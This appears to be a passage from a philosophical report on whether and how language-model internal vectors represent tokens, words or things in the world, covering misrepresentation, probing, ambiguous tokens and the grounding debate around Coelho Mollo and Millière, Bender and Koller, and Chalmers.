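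When the model writes new text, there is no existing next token to match, so the standard must come from the model's past, as it does for a heart. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) defends a theory in which a heart has the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped their owners survive by doing so, which explains why hearts still exist.

### The function of a part and of the whole

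The comparison with hearts also raises a difficulty for the defender's reply. A heart helps an animal survive, but its function is to pump blood. Similarly, the whole model's function may be to predict the next token, while the function of a vector in the middle layers is to record that the text is about spiders. Training would have favoured this record because it helps the model predict tokens, but the record would still be about the text's topic.

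The training signal supports this division of labour, because errors at later positions also shape the vector at an earlier one, as Wu and colleagues' formula shows. Even if a vector's function were always to reduce error, that would include error in predicting later tokens as well as its own next token. The final vector is an exception. Only the unembedding step uses it, so its function is largely the same as the whole model's.

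A vector can be correct or mistaken even though it is new in every run. Training selects the weights, so the vector itself has no history that could give it a function, but the same is true of each firing of a neuron in the visual cortex. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe neurons there as having the function of detecting edges, because evolution selected them for doing so. A neuron that fires without an edge misrepresents, even though that particular firing has no history. The equivalent in a transformer would be a direction in the vector space together with the weights that write to it and read from it. Training shapes both, and an individual vector can then be correct or mistaken depending on where it lies along the direction.

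Harding proposes a way to test whether a vector misrepresents a property of the input. In one imagined case, BERT, an older transformer, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that a vector misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the vector so that the stand-in probes identify "waltzes" as a noun, while leaving other properties nearly unchanged. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original vector misrepresented the part of speech.

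A vector can also be right when the output is wrong. In the letter-counting experiment, probes recovered the correct number of "i"s even when the model gave the wrong one. If the vector's meaning were the output, its content would have been wrong too. In Yetman's map analogy, a traveller who lines up the compass rose backwards will reliably get lost, even though the map shows the streets correctly. The letter-counting case isn't quite as clear, because a probe's success doesn't show that the model was using the count.

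*Use and usability* suggests that limiting the readout can be enough to account for error, without a full theory of function. If even the best linear probe puts some vectors on the wrong side of its boundary, those vectors might count as misrepresentations. However, the error then depends on the choice of probe. The paper adds that information formatted for a hypothetical decoder may not deserve the name "representation" if no other part of the system receives it.

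### One token, several contents

So far, this report has used "the token" to mean both a unit of the vocabulary and what that unit refers to. Different tokens can refer to the same thing. "Paris" and its Chinese name, "巴黎", name the same city but share no row of the unembedding matrix. Even within English, GPT-2 has separate tokens for "Paris" with and without a space in front. Two vectors that lead to "Paris" and "巴黎" have different meanings if a vector means its next token, but the same meaning if it means the city. This distinction matters in practice when English words appear in middle layers before a Chinese answer.

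The reverse also happens. "May" can be a month or a verb, but GPT-2's vocabulary doesn't distinguish them. Suppose the unembedding rows are (1, 1) for "May", (1, 0) for "June" and (0, 1) for "Could", and two texts produce these final vectors:

| Text so far | Vector | "May" | "June" | "Could" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Her birthday is in" | (2, 1) | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| "He knocked and asked:" | (1, 2) | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

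Both vectors predict "May" with the same probability, and only the other likely tokens reveal that one concerns a month and the other a request. Defining meaning by the whole distribution therefore distinguishes them. But the same definition gives "Paris" and "巴黎" entirely different meanings, although they name the same city. It also gives the texts "01" and "10" from the belief-state example the same meaning, because they have the same next-token distribution, although their continuations differ after that token.

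A prediction of "the" is harder still to interpret. The word doesn't name anything, and it could follow "She opened" in a story about a safe or "He crossed" in one about a river. We have seen that models sometimes prepare for words beyond the next one. If a model has already prepared for "safe" or "river", its vectors at "opened" and "crossed" hold quite different content, even though both predict "the". Treating the next token as each vector's meaning would give them the same meaning despite this difference.

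Some tokens are only the beginning of a word. If a tokenizer splits "photosynthesis" and "photography" after "photo", a text about leaves and a text about cameras can lead to the same token. A reader who sees "photo" in a readout would have to guess which word the model will write. The "black" of "black hole" presented the same problem with whole words instead of fragments.

The use condition can decide some of these cases. Under it, a vector represents a country if later layers use it to answer questions about the country's capital, language and continent. It represents the word if they use it to find a rhyme or a first letter, and the same vector can do both. The question hardly arises for the vector after the last layer, because a token's row multiplies it in the same way whether the token is a month or a verb.

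### The word or the city

Even if later layers use a vector to answer questions about Paris, it's disputed whether the vector is about the city or only about how people use the word "Paris" in writing. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the sceptical side its best-known example. Two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable, and a highly intelligent octopus listens in. It has never seen anything the messages describe, but it learns their patterns well enough to impersonate one of the people after cutting the cable. Its messages may look sensible, but the octopus seems to mean nothing by words such as "coconut".

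Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when someone asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that language models often answer such questions plausibly, and they consider a version of the story in which nobody ever notices that the octopus has replaced one of the speakers. The sceptical argument still applies to this version, because it doesn't depend on the octopus performing poorly.

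A stronger version of the argument uses a mirror image of our world, whose inhabitants use "left" for what we call right. Most people there write with what we would call the left hand, and their texts say that most people are right-handed. Those texts would match ours word for word, so the same training run would produce the same model with the same vectors. Yet "left" refers to opposite sides in the two worlds. Neither the numbers in a vector nor the way the layers use them can therefore determine which side the vector is about. A readout can't determine it either, because its only input is those numbers.

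Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept all of this, because in their view reference depends on history. In the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), they set two conditions drawn from theories like Millikan's. An internal state must stand in a suitable causal and informational relation to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Language models meet the first condition indirectly, through people who have seen the things they write about. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium depend on a similar chain of testimony. A model trained in our world would then inherit our meaning of "left".

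The second condition is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a model's immediate function is to predict tokens, which involves only language. Their main argument relies on later training, in which people compare pairs of answers. If the judges prefer the more accurate answer, training favours internal states that help the model get facts right, and the standard of success depends on the world. A model can have the function of getting facts right and still make many mistakes, just as an animal can often mistake harmless noises for predators.

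A sceptic can answer that the judges reward what they believe to be accurate. If they all share a false belief, training favours the false answer, so the function may only be to produce text that people approve of. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, defends a related view, that whole models represent a class of appropriate texts constructed by their makers rather than representing the world directly. The sceptic's position is close to the one it opposes when judges are well informed, because the facts explain much of what those judges approve of.

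Coelho Mollo and Millière make a more tentative argument about next-token training alone. A single state of the world can be described in a vast number of ways, so tracking the state is more efficient than memorising the descriptions. Their main example is the small transformer trained on Othello moves. When researchers changed its vectors so that a piece counted as "mine" instead of "yours", its predicted moves changed to match the altered board. The model's training never included a picture of a board, but tracking the board helped it predict the next move. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect such tracking only in limited areas because, unlike ordinary text, a game has a small set of pieces and exact rules.

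Their conclusion is also modest because they argue only that some internal states are about things outside language, not that the model understands those things. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of their later blog post, objected that engineers also tune the internal states of simple industrial controllers to guide successful behaviour. If those states qualify, having content is not much of an achievement. That may be acceptable, since a thermometer's reading can also be about the temperature. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that the relevant question is how a representation connects to things in the world, but argues that it remains open.

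The dispute about reference concerns single words such as "Paris", which are neither true nor false. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers argues for interpreting AI systems in terms of propositions, such as "it is hot outside", and attitudes towards them, such as belief, desire or a degree of confidence. A vector might produce the same token, "Paris", in a readout whether the model is treating "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" as true, considering it as a possibility or repeating someone else's claim. Chalmers describes logging all of a system's relevant attitudes over time as a central challenge. A list of tokens would be at most a small part of such a log.

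A vector's content may not match human concepts either. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models could track features of the world that help with prediction but that people have never distinguished. A readout restricted to existing words would then give the nearest word, which could misdescribe a feature that the vector represents accurately.
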